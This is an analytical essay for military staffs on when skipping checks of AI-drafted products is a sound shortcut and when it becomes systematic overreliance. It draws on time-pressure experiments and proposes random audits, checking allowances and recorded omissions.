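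The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It had access to all seven documents but not the internet, and its answers linked to the documents they drew on. Participants could use it for the first third of their time, the last third, the whole time, or not at all. In the ten-minute version, a third was 3 minutes 20 seconds.

The researchers chose the two limits after a pilot in which people with no limit took about 20 minutes on average. Ten minutes was about half that average, and thirty was about one and a half times it. A staff applying the results should probably judge its deadlines by the same proportions, so that 90 minutes counts as short for an estimate that normally takes three hours.

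### How the researchers scored the essays

An essay earned a point for each valid argument it made from a list drawn up in advance, each explicit reference to a document, and each explicit judgment of a document's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. An essay with four listed arguments, one explicit document reference and one repeated argument would score 4. The decision itself earned no points, because the task has no single correct answer.

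The group averages fell between about 2 and 6, which is low compared with the number of points available. *Measurement of Critical Thinking*, a 2026 conference abstract on this type of scoring, describes a task with 30 listed arguments.

A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers graded 100 of them by hand as a check. The two agreed 94.7 percent of the time on whether a given argument was present. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, since any one essay omits most of the arguments on the list. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is about the same as the figure in the abstract for trained human graders.

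### The order reverses with more time

| Chatbot available | Score in 10 minutes | Score in 30 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With ten minutes to work, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays, but with thirty minutes, those who started without it did. The statistical evidence is stronger for this reversal than for most of the individual comparisons.

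With ten minutes, the groups with early or continuous access to the chatbot each scored significantly higher than the group with late access. No other difference was significant, including those between either of these groups and the group without a chatbot. The early group scored 1.05 points higher than the group without a chatbot, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 2.3, calculated from the published standard errors. The case for using AI under time pressure therefore depends heavily on the late group's poor results, and 38 percent of that group described making little or no use of the chatbot. It may have arrived when they were busy finishing.

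At thirty minutes, no two groups differed significantly, so the advantage of starting alone is a trend. But the effect of access timing differed significantly between the two time limits (p < 0.001).

The thirty-minute trend also looks stronger when similar groups are combined. The late-access and no-chatbot groups both worked without a chatbot for the first twenty minutes. On average, they scored about 1.2 points higher than the two groups that had the chatbot from the start (95 percent interval roughly 0.3 to 2.0). Zhi, Kumar and Lee do not report this comparison, and choosing it after seeing the scores makes it weaker evidence than a planned test.

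### Why twenty more minutes added so little

People who started with the chatbot gained little from the longer limit because they added few ideas of their own. The researchers counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's answers. From the ten-minute to the thirty-minute version, this number rose by 2.10 for people without a chatbot and 1.80 for those with late access, but by only 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access. The early group added almost nothing in the thirty-minute version even though it had twenty minutes alone after the chatbot switched off, as much as the late group had.

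They also left some of the chatbot's ideas unused. When participants had continuous access and thirty minutes, the chatbot's answers contained an average of 6.73 valid arguments, while their essays contained 4.42. Copying every valid argument would have produced more than any group wrote. These participants seem to have stopped looking once they had a respectable answer. Trusting the chatbot too much can't explain the gap.

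The researchers suggest that the chatbot's first answers anchored participants' thinking. Those with continuous access and thirty minutes opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those without a chatbot. Low effort may also have played a part, because participants received a flat $4 or $8 depending on session length. An officer who has to defend an estimate at a briefing has more reason to keep working than they did.

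After writing the essay, participants summarized the documents from memory and were scored out of seven. With thirty minutes, people without a chatbot scored 2.99, those with late access 2.56, those with early access 2.23 and those with continuous access 2.03. Only the gap between continuous access and no chatbot was significant, though the gap between early access and no chatbot was a trend (p < 0.1). With ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly, because all of them remembered little, scoring about 2.

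Poor recall would matter if the staff later had to change its plan. In the RDSP, officers often wargame a change in their heads, and they can't notice that the change conflicts with a report they have forgotten.

### Two good ways to use a chatbot and one poor one

These results make opening the model first a reasonable choice for a staff with half the time it needs. Waiting until the end to consult it was the worst option in the experiment. The earlier experiments support making a first judgment alone, because people accepted more faulty recommendations when the advice came first. But those people only had to choose an answer, while participants in this experiment had to work through seven documents. Summarizing those documents was the most common use of early access in the ten-minute version.

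A staff that starts with a model gains only 0.71 points from another twenty minutes, so it should consider sending its order at ten minutes and giving the other twenty to the subordinate units waiting for it. A staff that starts without a model has more reason to keep the twenty minutes, because it gains about three points from them.

With enough time, the better approach is to form a view first and then ask the model to challenge it. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. With thirty minutes, people with late access to a chatbot and people without one made about the same number of arguments (5.25 and 5.12), but the late group's were significantly less one-sided. Based on these averages, the late group made about 0.9 arguments for the side they supported less, compared with about 0.4 in the group without a chatbot.

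One participant in the late group read the documents, decided, wrote the essay and then asked the chatbot whether the city should take the company's $19 million. The chatbot listed points on both sides, and the participant added financial benefits missing from the first draft. Eight people in this group had initially written only arguments against the offer, and they added an average of 2.22 arguments in its favor once they had the chatbot.

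The poor approach is to open the model first, as one would in a hurry, and then spend the full thirty minutes on the product. This scored about a point lower than starting alone. A staff that always used early access would average a higher score than one that never used a chatbot only if more than about 54 percent of its tasks were hurried. It would do better still to choose for each task according to the time available.

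### Whether a habit carries over

An officer who gets used to opening the model first during a crisis may keep doing so on a quiet day. Zhi, Kumar and Lee could not test this because each person took part once, under one time limit. The evidence for such a habit comes from elsewhere and is indirect.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when people lose AI help. In their first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available, and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of the last three and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. The comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and GPT-5 could help weak participants reach that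 minimum.

A second experiment used a pretest to fix this problem, and the effect shrank. People who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems and the others solved 77 percent. That difference was still significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was. The decline was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers, but they had chosen to use it that way, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

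These results may help explain why the early group in the essay experiment did so little after its chatbot switched off. They are weaker evidence about staffs, because an officer with plenty of time usually still has the model. In the earlier logic-puzzle experiments, people kept working fast after the researchers removed the timer, which is closer to the habit in question.

A tighter deadline may increase reliance on AI even when the task takes hours. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. For each recording of their work, a language model estimated how many steps the developer would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those steps that AI saved, so a developer who took 11 steps instead of an estimated 20 would score 0.45. The average score was 0.451 with one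 hour and 0.308 with four, a significant difference.

However, Padmakumar and colleagues ran the experiment to validate their score, and they assumed that a shorter deadline increases reliance. Neither the share of AI-written code that developers kept nor their own ratings differed significantly between the two groups. Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished programs less well. The exceptions were some who used AI heavily to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task and still understood their programs well.

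### Accurate answers and a forgiving score

The essay experiment is better evidence for using a model under time pressure than for leaving its work unchecked. In their own testing, Zhi, Kumar and Lee found no case in which the chatbot misreported a document or cited the wrong one, so participants who didn't check its answers probably lost little. Because the researchers planted no errors, the scores don't measure how many errors a hurried person would have caught.

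The scoring was also lenient about false statements, deducting one point for a fabrication, the same as for a writing error. At that penalty, the model would have to add about one uncaught false statement per essay to cancel early access's 1.05-point lead over no chatbot. If each false statement did five points' worth of harm, about one in every five essays would be enough. A false statement in an order that sends a battalion to a bridge could do far more harm than that.

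In the thirty-minute version, more than a third of the people who had the chatbot from the start described using it mainly to verify or clarify, by asking it to explain the documents and find supporting evidence. If a model has misread a report, asking it about the report again may only repeat the mistake. People with continuous access were also worse at rating the documents' trustworthiness, getting 34.0 percent right compared with 44.3 percent for people without a chatbot. The difference was significant, but the researchers advise caution because the overall effect was modest.

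A supervisor would have trouble noticing any of this. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ significantly by when they got access to the chatbot. Zhi and Lee (2026), in *Measuring AI Impact on Cognition*, point out that people who had the chatbot from the start could write better essays under time pressure while engaging less with the documents. So a good estimate is weak evidence that the officer read the sources, and so is the officer's word. A log of opened documents would be better evidence, though it wouldn't show how carefully the officer read them.

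The participants were also paid online workers with no special knowledge of the subject. An experienced logistics officer might do better alone in ten minutes than they did, and might need a model's summary less. Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, reports that Zhi hopes to study high-stakes work next, such as recruiters using AI to make hiring decisions.

No one has yet run such a study with staff officers, but an officer who has ten minutes and uses a model could still check a source. The officer could read the model's summary first, pick out the one claim that the recommendation depends on, and spend two minutes reading the original report that the claim came from.

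## How a sound shortcut becomes systematic overreliance

A staff may skip checking a model's work on Monday because an attack is six hours away, then skip it again on Friday, when the next attack is three days away. Skipping the check may be a reasonable risk the first time but a habit the second. To distinguish the two, an observer would need to know how much time the staff had, how often the model was wrong, what people checked, and who an error would have harmed. The table compares the main cases on these points.

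| Case | Time available | AI's error rate | Checking | Who would bear an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade orders at Fort Polk | About 23 hours per order | Unknown, though officers listed four kinds of error | Not measured | Battalions and companies |
| Mission analysis at the staff college | 5 hours by hand, 2 with AI | Unknown | Not measured | Subordinate units, in a real operation |
| Air Force DASH-2 and DASH-3 | Minutes | Scored afterward for two tools: about 30% and 3% | Not reported | Aircrews, in a real operation |
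| Division exercises without AI | Hours to days | Not applicable | Trainers saw no wargame in most exercises | Brigades and battalions |
| Strike-planning experiment | 90 seconds to replan | Participants knew plans would be valid but probably not the best | Mouse actions logged | The participant, who might miss a $60 prize |
| Logic puzzles | 60 seconds suggested | Researchers set it at 40% | Accepted errors counted, but not checks | Nobody outside the experiment |
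| Face matching | 2 to 10 seconds | Participants knew it was 7.7% | Impossible once the photographs had gone | Nobody outside the experiment |
| Seven-document decision | 10 or 30 minutes | Researchers' own tests found no misreported document | Opened documents counted | Nobody outside the experiment |

No case combines a known error rate, a record of checking and a unit that would suffer from a mistake. The only observers who recorded skipped checks on a real staff were watching divisions that wrote their orders by hand. The evidence therefore can't show whether any of these staffs was systematically overreliant. But a justified decision to skip a check can stop being justified in several ways, and a staff can watch for each.

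### Errors that nobody looks for

A staff learns of a model's errors when an officer finds one or when something goes wrong in the field. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one fuel request in ten. The supply officer checks the first 20 requests, corrects two, then stops for lack of time. The next 30 requests contain about three errors, but the officer records none. A battalion that receives too little fuel may blame the depot. After a month, the officer remembers a few early errors followed by a long period without any, although the model has not improved.

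Henley reports that operators in DASH-3 began as skeptics and steadily came to trust the AI more. They had worked with the tools and could see that some plans were unfinished, so they had some evidence for their trust, whereas the supply officer is confident only because no one has complained.

A staff can calculate how much evidence it needs. Suppose officers check n independent drafts and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small error rates, the limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

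| Clean checks | Upper limit by the rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 2 percent therefore takes about 150 checks that find none. The brigade at Fort Polk wrote three orders, so at one check per order it would need 50 such exercises. One serious error among the 150 checks would raise the upper limit on the rate to just over 3 percent.

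To drop a check, a staff only has to show that the error rate is below that check's break-even rate. In the earlier movement-table example, the full check broke even at 7 percent, so about 43 clean checks would be enough to drop it. The five-minute check of the road junctions broke even at just under 3 percent, so dropping that too would take about 108 clean checks.

Only checked drafts count toward n. A staff that has used 500 drafts and checked ten of them without finding an error can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 26 percent. The rule also assumes that a check finds every error. If officers find four in five errors, they need about 188 clean checks instead of 150 to support the 2 percent figure.

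### Thirty small risks

A 2 percent chance of serious error is often negligible for one product. But if a staff leaves 30 such products unchecked and their errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are sound is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent, so the chance of at least one serious error is about 45 percent.

Skipping the checks can still be the right choice, because if skipping one saves more than it loses on average, skipping 30 saves 30 times as much. The problem is that a commander may hear about a 2 percent risk on 30 separate occasions without ever hearing that the combined risk is 45 percent. The losses may also be worse in combination. A brigade can cope with one late convoy, or with one fuel point plotted in the wrong place, but a battalion that meets both may run out of fuel.

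The 45 percent figure changes if the products share a source. Suppose all 30 depend on one engineer report about a bridge, the report has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and the products contain no other errors. The chance of any error is now 2 percent, and the average number of wrong products is still 0.6. But if the report is wrong, all 30 products are wrong, and an officer who compares the movement table with the supply plan will find that they agree, because both repeat the mistake.

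A shared model can have a similar effect. Wright's transcript records that each staff section in Bell's brigade built its own bot, but the sections trained the bots on the same doctrine, procedures and formats. If a shared document contained an obsolete planning factor, several sections could use it. Models can also share a weakness, such as poor map reasoning, without sharing a document. In practice, some errors will be shared and others separate. With a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that spoils every product and a further 1 percent chance of a separate error in each product, the chance of at least one bad product is about 27 percent.

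Some checks are much more useful when products share a source. If ten minutes spent checking the engineer report protects 30 products, spending ten minutes on each product instead would waste time. Shared sources also weaken the statistical evidence, because 30 clean products built on one sound report are closer to one clean check of that report than to 30.

### Where the saved hours go

A model that drafts faster gives a staff time to check its work, but the staff may use that time for something else. Bell said his brigade used AI "to operate faster than Geronimo," the opposing force. He also told reporters, according to Breaking Defense, that it gave battalions and companies time to rehearse. In their Small Wars Journal article, Weist and Kepley at the staff college list the benefits of the saved time as more iterations, deeper analysis and less fatigue.

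These can all be good uses of an hour. A rehearsal may prevent more harm than another reading of an annex, and a wargame also tests the plan. But faster drafting may raise expectations of how much the staff can produce. Suppose a staff used to spend eight hours drafting an order, and a model cuts this to four. The staff spends two of the saved hours on checking. If the division then asks for two orders in the same period, drafting again takes eight hours, and both orders go unchecked, even though nobody decided that checking was no longer worthwhile.

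Armies have a strong reason to make that trade. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, argues that forces must keep a faster operational tempo than their adversaries, though he warns against overreliance on AI. The Fort Polk captains write in their Modern War Institute article that the tempo advantage would disappear if Russia or China adopted AI planning faster or more effectively. An army facing such competition could keep cutting its planning time just to match its adversaries' tempo.

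An essay in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, predicts that when machines set the pace, people will relieve bottlenecks by bundling decisions together and deferring too much to AI recommendations. The essay is an argument about future wars, and its central claim is not based on measurements. The shortcut it describes would still be easy to miss in a headquarters, because an officer who approves ten products at once has technically approved each of them.

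### New versions and new missions

An error rate describes a particular version of a model doing a particular task. In DASH-2, according to the U.S. Department of War, one adjustment to an algorithm would have removed most of a tool's invalid recommendations. A different adjustment could add more, so a staff that found no errors in 150 checks of last month's version has much weaker evidence about this month's.

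The staff doesn't have to start over, because a small sample can reveal a large change. If an update raises the serious error rate to 15 percent, 20 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error. At five minutes each, they would take an hour and 40 minutes. They are much less likely to reveal a small change. If the rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, they have only a 64 percent chance of finding an error, and a single error would not prove that the rate had changed.

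People can also carry trust from one tool to another. One participant in Boussemart and colleagues' strike-planning experiment was an experienced Air Force officer who had designed flight plans with a computer. The officer had learned to trust automation and considered the new algorithm's plans good enough. That trust did no harm in the experiment because the algorithm's plans were always valid. The same trust would be risky with a language model that can invent a checkpoint.

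A change of mission is harder to notice, because the screen looks the same. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional crisis in which an AI urges an officer to authorize fire over the Baltics. The officer hesitates, and a newly arrived colleague says that the system was almost always right during training events. A real staff could easily make the colleague's mistake of relying on that record, which is little evidence of how the system will perform in a situation that never came up in training.

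### Who gains the time and who bears the error

Headquarters write orders that other units carry out. At Fort Polk, a company would have walked to the wrong phase line while the officer who skipped the check was in a command post.

When a check is on the critical path, it delays the subordinate units' order, so they lose time whether or not the staff checks. In the movement-table example, if one table in twenty contains a conflict, the check saves each battalion an average of 14 minutes but delays its order by 20. A battalion commander who knew those numbers would probably prefer the earlier, unchecked order. If one table in ten contains a conflict, the check saves an average of 29 minutes, and the same commander would want the check.

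If a half-hour check of the fuel request is off the critical path, an officer who skips it gains time for other work or sleep. The battalions gain nothing, and they run short of fuel if the request is wrong. The officer may still be right to skip the check, but a staff should look harder at omissions like this one because the person deciding has a motive to think the risk is small.

Distance also keeps the staff from seeing the damage its errors cause. If the AI invents a checkpoint and a battalion guesses where it should be without telling anyone, the staff records another success. The battalion's daily report could include a line for errors found in the order, which would take a minute to fill in and would give brigade some of the evidence it no longer collects itself.

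### Deadlines that a staff sets for itself

The case for skipping a check depends on what would happen if the product were late. Some deadlines come from the enemy, the tide or an allotted time to cross a bridge, while others come from the headquarters' own calendar.

An article from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, republished by Small Wars Journal, describes a hypothetical division that loses half its bridging equipment during a river crossing. The commander needs a plan at once, but the next planning meeting is three hours away and the next order is due in 14 hours, so the schedule is too slow. On another day, the same schedule could rush the staff needlessly by requiring slides at 4:00 for a briefing that could just as well start at 4:30.

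If a 20-minute check delays only that briefing, and the order still goes out on time, the battalions lose nothing. The officers due to attend lose little if they hear of the change early enough to do other work. Before a staff cites a deadline to justify skipping a check, someone should ask who set the deadline and what would happen if it moved by 20 minutes. A staff that can't answer has no estimate of the value of its time, which is half of the expected-cost test.

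### Evidence that officers may distrust AI

None of this makes overreliance inevitable. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of "Black Box Warfare," a study that tested a replica of a military AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study found strong evidence that participants were averse to the AI's advice, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced the aversion.

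That is a far larger military sample than any in the table, and it should make commanders wary of assuming that their officers trust AI too much. But the possible deaths are more immediate to an officer making a targeting decision than to one checking a movement table or a fuel request, so officers may accept a model's version of those documents more readily. Too much distrust is also a problem, since an officer who redoes a sound estimate by hand has less time for work that might matter more. A staff needs to find out whether it trusts AI too much or too little, and general warnings to "be careful with AI" won't help it do that.

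### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two low-effort ways to make people check more. Its 93 participants used an AI dashboard, whose assessments were imperfect, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. One group received a warning that the system could make errors, another a reminder that they were responsible for the decision, and a third only general information.

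The warning increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who received it visited an average of 15 pages at one detailed level of the dashboard, compared with 8 in the group with general information. In the second task, they spent 32 seconds at another level, compared with 15. Most other measures did not differ significantly. The reminder made people feel more responsible, but they checked no more than the group with general information.

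Neither message led to significantly better choices. Every group picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who checked more tended to choose better, but this may be because careful people do both. The warned group rated its decisions more highly than the group given general information did. Such a warning may therefore lead staff to check more and feel more confident without making fewer errors.

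A wider review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies studied. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. This conflicts less with Kupfer and colleagues' results than it first appears to, because most studies in the review measured whether people relied on the AI, and few measured whether they had checked it. The job-applicant experiment measured both, and only checking increased.

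Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people in three fields verify errors and rely on it appropriately. A staff could therefore replace "this draft may contain errors" with "this model underestimates night marches." Reading that takes a few seconds, but finding the faults and keeping the list current takes more work. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to break models in training so that officers see the limitations before an operation, and the faults found there could go on the list.

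Even an accurate warning can make people rely on an algorithm too little. Boussemart and colleagues told participants that their algorithm's plans would be correct but probably not optimal, and some participants refused to use it at all. After watching the sessions, the researchers suspected that these people had the most trouble when the priorities changed, but they did not analyze the data to check.

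### Audits, allowances and short lists

A random audit measures the error rate, which is unknown in most of the cases. Someone other than the drafter picks a few products at random and checks them fully. A staff that produces 30 products a day and audits three, at 20 minutes each, spends an hour a day and completes 150 checks in 50 days. It can detect a sudden deterioration much sooner. If a fifth of the products become faulty, 12 audits over four days have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one error.

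The audit's main purpose is to measure the error rate, so it can take place after the order has gone out. That way it delays nobody, and the staff may still be able to issue a correction. The selection has to be random, because officers who choose which drafts to audit may choose short ones and learn little about the rest. No trial seems to have tested random audits on a staff that uses language models, so the argument for them is statistical.

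A checking allowance is an amount of officer time that a staff sets aside, before planning starts, for verification. Five percent is 72 minutes of a 24-hour planning period and 12 minutes of a four-hour one. The optional 25 percent reserve in the Army's staff guide can't replace this allowance, because late work can easily use it up. When the allowance is fixed in advance, a tired officer doesn't have to justify each check over something more urgent. No study has tested this directly, but it fits Harrell's finding that cells with no scheduled time for a wargame tended not to hold one.

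When the model is good, the staff spends the allowance checking products that were already sound. The allowance should therefore go first to work that runs parallel to the critical path, where checking does not delay the order. The staff can also come to treat the allowance as a maximum. If it finds two serious errors in the first ten minutes of checking, the draft is worse than expected, and the staff should be ready to exceed the 72 minutes.

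A short list of items that officers always check protects against errors whose harm a later correction could not undo. For a brigade order, it might contain the no-fire areas, the grid references for artillery targets, and any time at which two units use the same road or bridge. The staff writes the list once, in training, and can start with the faults it has seen. Officers then don't have to decide under pressure what matters most, but they may pay less attention to anything that isn't on the list. Lists also tend to grow after every accident, so a staff could limit this one to five items and remove one whenever it adds another.

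Citations would make all of these checks faster. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that sources make an answer easier to verify, while explanations can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A model that cites the paragraph of the division's order supporting each crossing time is therefore more useful to a checker than one that explains why the time is sensible.

### Recording what nobody checked

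When a staff skips a check, it can record the omission as an accepted risk. One line is enough and takes about a minute to write: "Crossing times not compared with 1st Battalion's schedule. Operations officer accepted at 0340. Review before the noon update." From these entries, the commander can see how many small risks have accumulated, and the next shift can see what remains to be done. If the staff also sends the line to the battalions, the one most affected can make the comparison itself.

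A record like this only works if it names the missing check, because a standard notice that AI helped to write the order would not show a battalion where to look. Civilian cases suggest that such a notice would not excuse the headquarters either. In a case that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts have also sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had made up. Military law differs, but by the same reasoning, a professional who passes on a model's statement is responsible for verifying it.

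Recording omissions can become an excuse, because an officer who has written "accepted" beside 30 of them may feel that the matter is closed. The person who accepts the risk should therefore have authority over the units that would suffer from it, and the entry should expire. In the example, the operations officer has to make the comparison by noon or accept the risk again.

### When a check becomes a signature

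All mandatory checks face the objection that people will sign for them without doing them. A tired officer with four minutes left to complete five checks will tick all five boxes. The commander then has a record that every check was done, which could be worse than having no record because it gives the commander less reason to worry.

Military history offers some support for the objection. In Vietnam, as Gallitelli recounts, American headquarters measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors. A later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. A headquarters that counts completed checks can expect similarly exaggerated reports.

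The best reply is to ask for a result instead of a signature. The officer who checks the fuel request writes "800,000 gallons needed for four days, 200,000 on hand, request 600,000." That is harder to produce than a signature without doing the work, particularly if the total is blanked out in the draft the officer receives. An auditor can redo the sum in two minutes. The named validators that the Fort Polk captains recommend would also have a specific result to vouch for.

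The staff must also be willing to drop checks. If officers have checked 43 movement tables on the current version and found no errors, the full check may no longer be worth 20 minutes of every battalion's time, and they should be able to say so openly. Keeping it in place forever would encourage officers to sign for checks they haven't done. This does not fully answer the objection, because an officer can still copy a figure from a colleague. But random audits would catch some of the copying, and officers would have less to fake if the list had five items instead of fifty.

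### Signs of a habit

Some signs of overreliance are visible while people work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip with a chatbot. The researchers had planted plausible false statements in the chatbot's answers. People who accepted many of these statements tended to skip the initial reading of the task, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked a follow-up question and then accepted it. People who accepted few read the task carefully first and often edited what they had pasted.

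These are correlations from students and other volunteers at two universities, and a log doesn't show why someone pasted a paragraph. An officer who copies a model's weather summary without reading it closely may be making a very good decision. Asking officers whether they rely too much on the model won't resolve this either, since self-ratings barely varied between groups in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Testing whether the omissions change with the circumstances is more useful.

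| What to look at | Defensible omission | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason | An officer can name the skipped check and what the time went to instead | "It's always been right" |
| The evidence | Enough recent clean checks on this version and this kind of task | The number of drafts the staff has used |
| A day with plenty of time | Officers resume the check | Officers still skip it |
| An update or a newly found error | Officers check more for a while | Nothing changes |
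| Products with different stakes | Officers skip the weather summary and check the no-fire areas | Officers skip both |
| The units below | They know which parts nobody checked | They find out from the error |
| A day without the model | The staff plans more slowly | The staff can't plan |

Soon after taking command, Bell saw a habit of this kind with an older technology. At a night live-fire exercise, a squad leader radioed a team leader about ten meters away. The brigade then made its units run the first iterations of each live-fire exercise without digital systems and add them back later. A staff could do the same with one planning cycle in training.

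It could also compare a hurried day with a quiet one. Suppose officers open the source documents for two drafts in ten when they have four hours to plan. If they open them for eight in ten when they have 24 hours, the deadline probably explains most of the difference. If they still open them for only two in ten, the deadline was not the reason they skipped the other eight.
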